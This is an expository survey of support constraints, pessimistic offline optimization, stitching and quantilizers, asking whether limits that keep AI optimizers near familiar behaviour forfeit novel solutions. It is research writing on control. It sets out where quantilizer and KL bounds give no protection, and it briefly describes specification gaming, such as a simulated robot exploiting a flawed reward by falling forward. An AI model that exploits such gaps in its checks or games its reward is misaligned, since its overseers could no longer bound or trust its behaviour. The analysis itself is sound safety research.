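# Do support constraints forfeit the novel solutions wanted from advanced AI?

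## What a support constraint is and why it might cost novelty

A support constraint is a rule that restricts an optimizer to options like those in its data. An optimizer is a procedure that searches a set of options for the one with the best score, such as a program that proposes drug molecules or a planner that steers a robot. The score usually comes from a model fitted to data, because testing every option in the real world would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Such a model tends to be wrong about options unlike those in its data. Engineers, chemists and machine-learning researchers have all developed rules of this kind, under different names. Some AI safety researchers propose a similar rule for far more capable systems, which would carry out only plans whose consequences a trusted model can predict.

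People want advanced AI largely to do what nobody has managed yet, but a support constraint seems to forbid unprecedented solutions, such as a new kind of drug or plan.

### A line that fits almost everywhere

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) give a simple example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. A doctor can give a treatment at any dose from 0 to 1. The true benefit rises linearly to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over the whole range, fits a straight line through the origin. The best fit has a slope of 99.5. It is off by at most 1.5 points up to a dose of 0.99, and its root-mean-square error over the whole range is below 6.

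An optimizer looking for the best dose picks 1, because the line rises over the whole range. The predicted benefit at that dose is 99.5, but the true benefit is zero.

An option can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it, so a search for the top score systematically finds overrated options as well as good ones. High average accuracy does little to prevent this, because the region where the model is wrong counts for only 1% of the average, but the optimizer chooses an option from that region. Bastani and colleagues admit that such a steep drop is unlikely in practice. They needed it because their example has one variable, and a problem with hundreds of variables has many more regions where a model can be wrong.

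Planners for simulated robots show the same pattern. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that sample 300 action sequences, keep the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, sample again around those, and repeat. In a task where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the plans worked 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though their predicted outcomes kept improving. The size of the effect varied across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved, and the other six failed at most 8%.

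*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if the set of available policies (rules for choosing actions) is rich enough, an imperfect model, however accurate, always ranks some pair of them the wrong way round, even among nearly optimal policies. The proof doesn't show that an optimizer will land on such a pair, and the paper also bounds the damage. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 per step and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 1%. Then for an effective planning horizon of up to 11 steps, the model can never rate one policy better by more than one full step's reward when the other is actually better by more than that amount. Cutting the error a hundredfold extends that horizon to 101 steps.

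The line in the dosing example is a very small *world model*, a model that predicts the consequences of actions and can be used to check a plan. Its *support* is the set of inputs, actions or designs that the data cover well enough for people to trust the predictions there. Here that is the whole range from 0 to 1, by any ordinary measure of coverage. The *validated region* is the part of the space where someone has tested the model and found it accurate enough, and here it stops at 0.99. Support is judged from the coverage of the data rather than from tests of accuracy, so either region can be larger than the other.

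### Where the limit can sit

Some limits apply to designs. A chemist's program, for example, may be allowed to propose only molecules that resemble measured ones, a range chemists call the model's applicability domain. In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021), an optimizer without such a limit chose a best engine with negative predicted emissions. The paper then confined the search to the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every data point. A cruder version is a box that runs from the smallest to the largest recorded value of each variable. Either way, the optimizer solves the same problem with one added condition, that the solution lie in a chosen set V, as *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) sets out. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*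 (2021) limits the search more softly, by training the model not to overestimate unfamiliar designs near the data, so that the search is less likely to stray.

Other limits apply to actions. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour. Its rule excludes any action whose probability under the recorded behaviour is below some threshold, and lets the system choose freely among the rest. The paper distinguishes this from making the system stay close to the recorded behaviour. If the record comes from someone acting almost at random, a system that stays close to it will also act almost at random, even where the data are good enough to learn something much better.

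Many methods nevertheless require a system to stay close to a *base policy*, meaning some trusted behaviour. They often measure departures from it by *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of actions drawn from a base policy, is a related approach. The complaint about novelty appears in this literature too. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that Kumar and colleagues' rule stops a system from learning to generalise beyond its dataset and so limits its performance.

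The limit that matters most for AI safety applies to predicted situations. It allows any action whose consequences the world model can be trusted to predict. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes systems with three parts: a world model, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the AI's behaviour meets that statement. The paper calls for the world model to include an explicit record of where it applies. In the most ambitious version, built on verified physics, the statement of acceptable outcomes also requires that the system never enter conditions where current theories are not known to be accurate. A *guardrail* is a simpler check that rejects an action when its estimated chance of harm exceeds a threshold.

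### Two losses

A constrained optimizer can fall short of the best possible result in two ways. Write f for true value, x\* for the best solution anywhere, x_V for the best solution in the permitted region V, and x̂ for the one that the optimizer picks. Then

f(x\*) − f(x̂) = [f(x\*) − f(x_V)] + [f(x_V) − f(x̂)].

The first bracket is the *constraint loss*, the value that the rule makes unattainable. The second is the *selection loss*, the value lost when a wrong prediction leads the optimizer to choose something worse than the best permitted option.

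Some invented facts added to the dosing example show how they trade off. Doses can go up to 2, but nobody has tried one above 1. The true benefit climbs again past 1, reaches 180 at a dose of 1.6, and falls back to 20 at a dose of 2. The fitted line keeps rising, so the optimizer always selects the highest dose allowed.

| Highest dose allowed | Best true benefit allowed | True benefit of the dose picked | Constraint loss | Selection loss | Total shortfall |
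|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 51 | 129 | 0 | 129 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 (no constraint) | 180 | 20 | 0 | 160 | 160 |

A constraint can improve the result even when it excludes the optimum. Restricting the optimizer to the validated region, for example, halves the shortfall from 160 to 80, although the best dose lies outside that region. Restricting it to the support gives a slightly worse result than no constraint, because the dose at the edge of the data happens to be the worst one. A limit of 1.6 would have left no shortfall, but nobody with data only from 0 to 1 could have known to set it there.

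Shrinking the region can never reduce constraint loss. It normally reduces selection loss, but this isn't guaranteed, and a badly placed limit can do harm. When Tian and colleagues clipped every planned action to the range of the training data, success on the two-room task above rose from 39% to 52%. On a second navigation task, success fell from 77% to 70%, although the share of solved problems that the planner later lost also fell, from 7% to 1%. Constraint loss seems to have outweighed a small improvement in selection there. On a robot arm task, success fell from 64% to 61% and the share of lost problems did not change. The failing plans on that task used ordinary actions in sequences that the model mispredicted.

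Kumar and colleagues formalized the same split in an upper bound on a system's shortfall, which is the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the best policy lies from the permitted set. The second is the error in the system's value estimates, multiplied by a factor for how far permitted policies can stray from the data. Widening the set lowers the first term and raises the second. Because this is only a bound, it shows the direction of each effect but not its size in a real case.

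Selection loss, the gap in value between the best option and the one chosen, is easy to confuse with disappointment, the gap between the chosen option's estimated and true value. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing among treatments after an experiment, calls the first "regret" and the second the "winner's curse". Bastani and colleagues give an extreme case of disappointment without selection loss. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could beat a random one, and the standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%. The gains weren't real, but the selection loss was zero because no better assignment existed.

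### The dilemma, and kinds of novelty

The clearest argument that constraint loss must be large for anything new comes from protein design. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) write in *Is novelty predictable?* that to find a protein with properties nobody has observed, a design program has to consider sequences far from its training data, where its model is least trustworthy. Trusting the model there is likely to produce "rubbish", but "if one does not extrapolate, one cannot find novelty". Their earlier paper, *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (2020), adds that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty also become unreliable away from the data. It also notes that the design problem is easy if the solution lies within the training data's region.

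How serious the bind is depends on what "new" means, and Fannjiang and Listgarten separate three kinds of novelty. A protein can have a new sequence but a familiar structure and function, which is enough to get around a patent. It can have a new structure, like a scaffold built to hold a known functional site in place. Or it can have new properties, such as brighter fluorescence than any known protein, which requires a new sequence and probably a new structure. Novelty of properties ranges from a melting point one degree higher, which barely counts, to what they call "radical novelty", a fundamentally different outcome such as an enzyme that catalyses a reaction in a completely different way from any known enzyme. In 2023 they thought machine learning might already be close to reliable for milder novelty, but that radical novelty was much more elusive.

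### Unseen is not the same as unreliable

The dilemma relies on the unstated premise that a model fails wherever data are absent. This is often roughly true of models learned purely from examples, but in general a model can succeed where data are absent and fail where they are present. Much of the question about novelty depends on this difference between where data are missing and where the model fails.

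*Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) calls staying inside the convex hull of the data a necessary but insufficient condition for trusting a model. The dosing example shows that it is insufficient, since the fatal dose lies within the range of the data. The claim that it is necessary is harder to defend. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that with more than about 100 variables, a new data point almost never falls inside the hull of the old ones. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. Taken at face value for 100 dimensions, it implies that new points would usually fall inside the hull only after about 11 trillion samples. Image classifiers are trained on far fewer samples and still work well on new images.

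Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that most new pictures do fall inside the hull in a network's last hidden layer, which represents a picture by features the network has learned. Whether something counts as "outside" therefore depends on how one describes it. According to both papers, hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy, and Bonnasse-Gahot found that measures of closeness to the training data were better guides.

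Some models also stay accurate far from any data. Fannjiang and Listgarten expect models built from biophysics, with little fitting, to be about equally accurate across the whole space of proteins, though learned models are more accurate close to the data. An *exact checker* is even more reliable, because it is a test that gives the correct result for every candidate, however unfamiliar, as a proof checker does for formal proofs. Some novelty is *recombination*, a new whole built from parts or steps that the data cover separately.

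*MOReL* (2020), a method for learning from recorded behaviour, sorts situations into known and unknown and heavily penalises plans that enter the unknown. The paper acknowledges that the model may be accurate in some situations the method marks as unknown, so some of the constraint loss adds no safety. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) instead penalises plans in proportion to the model's estimated error, so they can still enter unfamiliar situations where that estimate is low. But the estimate then has to be right in situations where nobody has checked it.

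Requiring a model to be accurate only where a solution depends on it also helps. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* that, for several classes of problem, a model that is good along the optimizer's own search path is sufficient, whatever its errors elsewhere. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to aircraft, requiring the model to be valid only in the conditions that a design's own manoeuvres reach. Requiring validity across all flight conditions would rule out good designs because the model is invalid in conditions they never meet.

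So a rule against the unfamiliar forbids radical novelty almost by definition, while a rule against unreliable predictions forbids only the part of it that nobody can yet predict or check. The size of that part is an empirical question, and no single kind of evidence settles it. Theorems establish what is possible in the worst case, under assumptions that real problems may not meet. Games and simulations let researchers measure both losses, because the true value of every option is available, but the worlds are small. Laboratory tests of proteins, molecules and wings use real physics instead of a model, but they measure constraint loss poorly because they show how good the chosen designs are and almost never how good the best untried design would have been. The record of AI discoveries shows which unprecedented results people have already obtained and what checks they passed, but it covers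 only successes, and nobody repeated the same searches under a tighter rule.

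## What theory says about solutions found from fixed data

Constraint loss measures how far the best permitted solution falls short of the best solution overall. This can overstate what the constraint forfeits, because the best solution overall may be impossible to find from the data. Since 2015, several theorems have shown that this happens even with functions that are easy to learn and easy to optimize.

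### Learnable, optimizable and still out of reach

Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, asked whether data that are good enough for learning a function are also good enough for finding its maximum. In their setting, *optimization from samples*, an algorithm receives a list of randomly drawn options with their true values and must then name one option without further testing. The number of samples can grow only polynomially with the problem's size n (as n² or n³, for example, but not 2ⁿ). Computing time is unlimited.

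The main example is *maximum coverage*. Suppose a company can advertise on k of n websites with overlapping audiences, and a selection of websites is worth the total value of everyone who sees at least one advertisement. If the company can look up the value of any selection, a greedy method that keeps adding the website that brings in the most new value always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Such functions are also learnable from polynomially many samples, meaning that an algorithm can learn to predict the value of nearly all selections drawn the same way as the samples to within any fixed percentage.

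Balkanski and colleagues nevertheless proved that no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result from polynomially many samples. For coverage functions in general, the guarantee can't be better than roughly n^(−1/5), where n is the number of websites. Ignoring constants, that is a tenth for 100,000 websites and a hundredth for 10 billion. If the audience grows only polynomially with n, the proven limit is 2^(−Ω(√log n)), where Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor. This limit shrinks more slowly but still goes to zero. Both limits hold for every distribution of samples, so a better-designed random survey would not help. The impossibility remains even if the company already knows who visits each website and lacks only the value of each visitor.

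The proof constructs a case in which random samples can't reveal the best selection. In an example with 100,000 websites, the company can buy 100 advertisements. Ignoring small corrections, the construction has ten groups of 100 websites each, and the other 99,000 are "masking" websites. In the good group, the audiences overlap so little that the whole group reaches a large total. In each of the other nine, they overlap so heavily that the whole group reaches at most about a tenth of that total. The overlap appears only when a selection includes more than a few websites from the same group.

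A random selection of up to about 1,000 websites contains only about one from each group, which is too few to tell a good group from a bad one. A much larger selection contains so many masking websites that they reach everybody on their own, so its value is the same whichever group is good. The algorithm may work out what the ten groups are, but it has to guess which one to buy, because the samples almost certainly contain no information about that. A learned model can still be accurate on nearly every selection, since the value of so few depends on which group is good, but its errors fall on the few selections that an optimizer would want.

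Convex functions have the same problem, which is more surprising because they are shaped like a bowl, and anyone who can measure the slope can walk downhill to the minimum. Balkanski and Singer (2017), in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function*, proved that the number of samples needed for any non-trivial approximation is in general exponential in the number of dimensions, even when the function is learnable. They also found strong limits for functions with extra regularity, such as a bound on steepness. Qian and colleagues restate the result for convex functions with values between 0 and 1, where no algorithm can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum from polynomially many samples. Yet the number of samples needed to learn these functions to a given average accuracy grows only linearly with the dimension. Balkanski and Singer, in *Minimizing a Submodular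 Function from Samples*, proved the same limit of 1/2 for a class of functions with diminishing returns and showed that a trivial algorithm achieves it.

### Value that was never available

The algorithms in these theorems can choose any option, not just familiar ones, and they still fail. On such problems, lifting a support constraint would expose a system to bad choices without enabling it to find the optimum. Part of what a constraint seems to forfeit was therefore never available without new data. This was true of the second peak in the invented dosing example, at a dose of 1.6, because the data stop at a dose of 1 and contain no sign of it. A fairer measure of what a constraint forfeits would compare its result with the best that any method could reliably get from the same data.

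Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, study how often a learned model ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. Their upper bound on this error adds the ranking error on the training data to terms for the model's flexibility, the limited number of samples, and the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs. More data of the same kind reduces the sample-size term but not the mismatch. They relate the part of the error that no method can remove to the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data, and identify a regime where every offline method extrapolates too optimistically.

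It is less clear how much of this applies to real problems, because the impossibility theorems show only that a class contains some hard functions, and those functions were constructed to be hard. Designing a drug or a bridge may be much easier. The theorems also depend on how much information the samples contain. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) gives the algorithm more, which in the advertising example would mean seeing who each sampled selection reached as well as the total. The algorithm can then reach a constant fraction of the optimum again, though only for some distributions of samples.

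The choice of tests matters even more. The greedy method reaches 63% with polynomially many lookups because it chooses each lookup based on the earlier ones. On the hard coverage functions, a moderate number of chosen tests therefore achieves what no polynomial number of random samples can. This favors collecting new data over trusting the old model further from the data it was fitted to.

Qian and colleagues also describe a positive result, a theorem by Rosenfeld and others, for an optimizer that only has to match the best option in a sampled part of the space, rather than the best option anywhere. A class of functions is optimizable in this weaker sense if and only if it is learnable. An optimizer under a support constraint has a similar goal.

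### Pessimism needs data only on the good path

The best-known guarantee for sequential decisions comes from *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020). Offline RL is reinforcement learning from a fixed record of past behaviour, which here is a set of episodes, each H steps long, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The paper's method works backwards from the last step. For each action in each situation, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. It then picks the highest-scoring action in each situation. This is a soft support constraint, since it puts unfamiliar actions at a disadvantage without forbidding them.

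Write π\* for the best policy, π̂ for the learned one, and V(π) for the expected total reward of a policy from a given start. Then, with high probability,

V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 × [ E\*Γ₁(s₁, a₁) + E\*Γ₂(s₂, a₂) + … + E\*Γ_H(s_H, a_H) ].

The left side is the learned policy's shortfall. Γ_h(s, a) is the penalty for taking action a in situation s at step h. It must be a valid margin of error, meaning that with high probability all the estimates lie within their margins at once. E\* is an average over the situations the best policy would meet and the actions it would take. So the shortfall is at most twice the uncertainty summed along the best policy's path, and uncertainty elsewhere doesn't affect this bound.

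The reason is easiest to see with a single step. Let μ be the true value of an action, m its estimated value and Γ its margin. Let a\* be the best action and â the one that the method picks. Then

μ(â) ≥ m(â) − Γ(â) ≥ m(a\*) − Γ(a\*) ≥ μ(a\*) − 2Γ(a\*).

The first and last inequalities hold because the margins are valid, and the middle one holds because the method picked the action with the highest penalized score. The chosen action's margin drops out, so the bound doesn't depend on how well the data cover the poor options.

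Suppose treatment A has a true value of 0.70 and an estimated value of 0.68, with a margin of 0.05. Treatment B, which doctors have tried once, has a true value of 0.40 but an estimated value of 0.95, with a margin of 0.60. Picking the highest estimate means picking B, which is 0.30 worse than A. The pessimistic method subtracts the margin from each estimate, which gives 0.63 for A and 0.35 for B, so it picks A.

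But the same data could have come from a world where B is really worth 0.90. The pessimistic method would still pick A there and lose 0.20. The guarantee would still hold, but it would only limit the shortfall to less than 1.20, which is uninformative because values run from 0 to 1 and no shortfall can exceed 1. In mathematical terms, the worry about novelty is that the bound is weak exactly when the best option is unfamiliar.

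Earlier theory mostly assumed that the data covered every situation and action reasonably well. Jin and colleagues dropped that assumption by isolating what they call spurious correlation, which arises because the same data determine both which action looks best and how wrong its estimate is. This correlation causes the winner's curse. The penalty removes the correlation from the bound, leaving only the uncertainty about the best path.

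When the number of situations is finite and the next situation is never random, the margin for each step is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the data contain that step's action, taken in the same situation and at the same point in the episode. A step with 100 recorded visits adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a step with 10,000 visits adds about 0.01. A step with no visits adds 1, as much as ten steps with 100 visits each, so a single unseen step on the best path can make the guarantee useless. The sum is then multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of the episodes and the number of situations and actions, which weakens the guarantee further.

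Jin and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage. For any algorithm, there is some problem and some dataset on which its shortfall averages at least a fixed fraction of the same sum. The two bounds differ by that multiplier and some constants. This result again concerns the worst case, and an algorithm that uses more information about its particular problem may do better.

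The guarantee also requires margins large enough to cover the errors in the estimates. Jin and colleagues construct such margins for problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and for some generalizations of these. Large neural networks have no such construction, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, warn that the approximate uncertainty estimates used with them can be less reliable in practice. Kim and colleagues also explain why caution suits offline optimization, which they call a "zero-round" version of active learning. In active learning, a system chooses its own tests, so it has reason to try uncertain options and learn from the results. When no tests are left, it can't find out that it was wrong until it acts.

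### Stitching

The count N adds up visits one step at a time, and those visits can come from different episodes. The data can therefore cover a good path well even if no episode follows it from start to finish. Researchers use the term *stitching* for assembling such a path from parts of different episodes.

Suppose every driver from home to work passes the same junction. Both before and after it, drivers can take a fast road (10 minutes) or a slow one (30 minutes). In the record, 100 drivers took the fast road and then the slow one, and another 100 did the reverse, so every trip took 40 minutes. No recorded driver took both fast roads, which would take 20 minutes, but 100 drivers took each of them, so the bound is the same as if 100 drivers had driven the whole route. A system that imitated the recorded drivers as closely as possible would never get below 40 minutes, except perhaps by mixing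 their habits at random.

This only works if the description of the situation at the junction includes everything that affects the second half. If the first fast road overheats the engine, the description must be "at the junction with a hot engine", and nobody has driven the second fast road in that condition. Whether the 20-minute route lies inside the support therefore depends on a fact about engines that may not be possible to determine from the recorded travel times.

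### Ten parts with ten options each

Designs can also be stitched together. Suppose a design has ten parts with ten options each, which makes 10 billion possible designs. An engineer has measured 1,000 random designs without error. Each option appears in about 100 of them, and each pair of options for two given parts appears in about 10. But the sample contains only one in every 10 million possible designs, so the best design is almost certainly not in it.

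If the score is additive, this doesn't matter. Suppose each part contributes between 1 and 10 points depending on its option, and the score is the sum. The best of 1,000 random designs would score about 83, and the best possible design scores 100. The whole function can be described with 91 numbers, one for the overall level and nine for the differences between options in each of the ten parts. A thousand measurements are easily enough to work these out, so the engineer can choose the best option for each part and know the score of a design that nobody has built.

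If any combination of options can interact in any way, the function is a table with 10 billion entries, and the engineer has filled in 1,000 of them. Those entries give no information about the rest, so the best measured design is the only defensible choice, because picking an unmeasured one would be a guess.

| How the parts interact | Unknown numbers | How often the data contain each relevant piece | Can 1,000 exact measurements identify an unseen optimum? |
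|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91 | each option, about 100 times | Yes |
| Each part with its neighbours in a chain | 820 | each neighbouring pair, about 10 times | Just about, in principle |
| Every part with every other, in pairs | 3,736 | each pair, about 10 times | Not without further assumptions |
| In any way | 10 billion | each whole design, almost never | No |

The third row shows that coverage alone isn't enough. The data contain every pair about ten times, but with 3,736 unknowns and 1,000 measurements, many different functions fit the data perfectly, and their best designs can differ.

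*Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general theorem. The graph has a node for each variable and a line between any two that interact. The function is then a sum of terms, one for each *clique*, a group of variables that are all linked to each other. The paper's bound on the shortfall requires the data to cover the best values within each clique, but no single design has to contain them all. With m options for each of d variables and evenly spread data, the penalty for poor coverage falls from a factor of m^d to a factor of m^c, where c is the size of the largest clique. In the ten-part example, it falls from 10 billion to 10 for the additive function and to 100 for the chain. When every part interacts with every other, the whole design is one clique and the bound doesn't improve.

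Kuba and colleagues point out that without any assumption about structure, a fully pessimistic method just returns the best design in the dataset. With a milder penalty, the coverage factor for an unseen optimum is still m^d. In one of their experiments, on a function where variables interact only with their neighbours in a ring, a method given the interaction graph stayed close to the optimum as the number of variables grew, while the best recorded design fell further behind. They also note that learning from recorded behaviour has a known structure of this kind, because the total reward is a sum over steps, but an agent controls only its actions directly, not the situations they lead to.

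A function can also have partial structure. For functions with diminishing returns, Balkanski and colleagues measure how far the function is from additive by its curvature, c. Each element adds at least a share 1 − c of its stand-alone value, whatever else is selected. If the samples include each element independently, the best possible guarantee is (1 − c)/(1 + c − c²) of the optimum. This is 100% for an additive function (c = 0), 40% at c = 0.5 and 9% at c = 0.9.

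All of this holds only if the true function fits the chosen form, as the theorem by Kuba and colleagues assumes. The theorem also assumes that different cliques don't vary too closely together in the data. If they did, nobody could tell which clique produced a good score. When the graph is unknown, the researchers' method estimates it. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and two variables don't interact, the average of the variables' product times the score should be near zero. The researchers are unsure whether the reverse holds in general, so an average near zero doesn't prove that there is no interaction.

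The engineer in the example can test additivity to some extent, because the 1,000 measurements are far more than are needed to determine 91 numbers. But if three particular options in the predicted optimum are disastrous together, there is about a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 designs contains all three. For a disaster that needs four particular options, the chance is about 90%. Structure makes it possible to use data to certify designs far outside the sample, but the certification then depends mostly on the assumption that no rare interaction spoils those designs, which random data test poorly.

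### Accuracy along the optimizer's path

A model can be useful without being right everywhere. Balkanski and colleagues give the example of functions where a selection is worth as much as its best member. Samples can be enough to optimize such a function even when they aren't enough to learn it everywhere. Qian and colleagues' result about search paths, mentioned earlier, rests on a more general condition, *algorithm-dependent learnability*. It requires that, with high probability, the model's prediction is within a fraction β of the true value for every option the optimizer evaluates while running on the model.

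A greedy method evaluates only a small part of the space. Choosing 10 websites out of 100,000 takes about a million evaluations, out of more than 10⁴³ possible selections. Qian and colleagues prove that accuracy on the evaluated options is enough for greedy and local search on functions with diminishing returns. Gradient descent on convex functions needs accurate slopes along the path instead of accurate values.

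The predictions have to be very accurate, though, because errors build up from step to step. By the paper's formula, a greedy method that picks ten elements using exact values achieves at least 65% of the optimum. If predictions can be off by 1%, the guarantee falls to 59%, and at 10% it falls to 30%. With a hundred elements to pick, an error of 1% cuts the guarantee from 63% to 31%. For gradient descent, the bound on the shortfall includes the error in the slope multiplied by the width of the search region, and further search does not reduce that term.

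A rule requiring accuracy everywhere in the permitted region is therefore stricter than the optimizer needs. But the impossibility theorems still apply. Qian and colleagues prove what follows if a model is accurate along the path, but not that data can produce such a model. For the hard coverage functions, data can't, because a model accurate enough along the greedy path would give a constant fraction of the optimum, and Balkanski and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee that from random samples. The path also depends on the model, so nobody knows where accuracy will matter until the model exists, and by then a fixed dataset offers no way to check it there.

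Qian and colleagues get around this in practice by building artificial search paths from the recorded designs and training a model on them. Their method had the best average rank of 25 methods on five standard benchmark tasks. But they describe the theorem as motivation for the method rather than proof that it works, because the artificial paths might not match the ones the guarantee depends on.

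## What theory says about departing from trusted behaviour

Limits that keep a system close to a trusted agent's behaviour don't require anyone to know where a model's predictions go wrong. We can calculate how much they reduce novelty, because "novel" here means something the trusted agent would hardly ever do.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base policy γ, such as the actions a human might take, each weighted by its probability. It ranks the actions by a score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until their combined probability reaches q, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 10% of what the human would do. With q = 1, it imitates the human. As q approaches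 zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer over everything the human has any chance of doing.

The score may leave out something important. In Taylor's example, a system whose task is to win money on the stock market has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the score misses. Nobody knows c, except that it is never negative. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by at most 1/q and never takes the others, so its probability P(a) is at most γ(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

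Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's, or ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

Taylor also proved that if the harm function is unknown, no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a rule takes some action a with probability above γ(a)/q, and the harm function is zero everywhere except at a, the rule's expected harm is more than 1/q times the base policy's. A rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible harm function therefore can't take any action a with probability above γ(a)/q. Within that limit, a rule maximises expected score by giving each action its maximum probability, from the highest-scoring down, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. Someone who knew more about the harm could do better, for example by ruling out actions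 known to be dangerous.

The guarantee requires hidden effects to be one-sided, a condition that *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes precise. Suppose 99% of a human's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 99. The human's hidden effects average zero, but a 0.01-quantilizer might pick only from the harmful 1% and lose 99 every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If only the harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization, never from anything in between.

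Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a full optimizer learned to lean forward and fall over. Quantilizers beat the full optimizer on all three tasks. However, only the robot's 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to a pinball game, which wasn't the task where quantilizers did best.

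### The price of move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's famous 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo wasn't a quantilizer. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, it first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. But we can use the 1 in 10,000 figure to work out what a quantilizer would have to give up to play such a move.

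If the base policy is a human player with a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37, and the score ranks that move above every alternative, a 0.1-quantilizer would play it once in 1,000 tries and a 0.01-quantilizer once in 100. Playing it half the time requires a q of 1/5,000. Playing it every time requires a q of 1/10,000, which raises the bound on harm to 10,000 times the base policy's harm.

A bad move in Go is harmless, but an equally unlikely action in medicine or engineering might not be. If the trusted human there caused a disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer's risk could be as high as 1%. Guaranteeing a risk of one in a million would require the human's rate to be one in 10 billion, and confirming that rate would take tens of billions of recorded actions.

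The 1% is an upper bound on the risk, reached only if all the disastrous actions score among the top 1 in 10,000. If the score were unrelated to disasters, the risk would stay at one in a million. The guarantee makes no assumption about how the score relates to disasters, so it provides no way to tell a brilliant rare move from a terrible one. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which won it for him, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google.

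The risk of departing from trusted behaviour rises much faster for plans than for single actions. In the table below, each ten-step plan counts as one action, on the assumption that one in a million of the human's plans ends in disaster.

| How likely the human is to take each step | Chance of the whole plan | Highest risk the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4 | 1 in 18 | 0.002% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |
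| 3 in 4 for nine steps, 1 in 10,000 for the other | 1 in 133,000 | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 100% (no protection) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 100% (no protection) |

Two steps as unlikely as move 37 would make the guarantee worthless, because they would multiply a one-in-a-million risk by 100 million. Ten steps that the human takes half the time would multiply it by only about 1,000, a tenth of the factor for a single move 37, although hardly any human would take all ten together. Limits of this kind therefore restrict recombination fairly little but rule out plans with several strange steps. This partly answers the objection that likely actions can't produce unlikely success, since a plan can be unlikely even when every step in it is likely.

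Steps that are ordinary on their own can still be disastrous together, like the options in the ten-part design. This matters if a system quantilizes each step separately. With q = 1/2 at each of ten steps, no step becomes more than twice as likely, but a particular sequence of ten can become 1,024 times as likely. Expected harm at most doubles if it adds up from step to step, but it can grow 1,024-fold if it comes from the combination. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

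### Best-of-n sampling and KL limits

The easiest way to build something like a quantilizer is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n actions from the base policy and takes the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Expected harm is therefore at most n times the base policy's, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. With 10,000 draws, move 37 has a 63% chance of turning up at least once. Raising that chance to 99% takes about 46,000 draws, and with that many, an action with a one-in-a-million base probability could be chosen up to 4.6% of the time.

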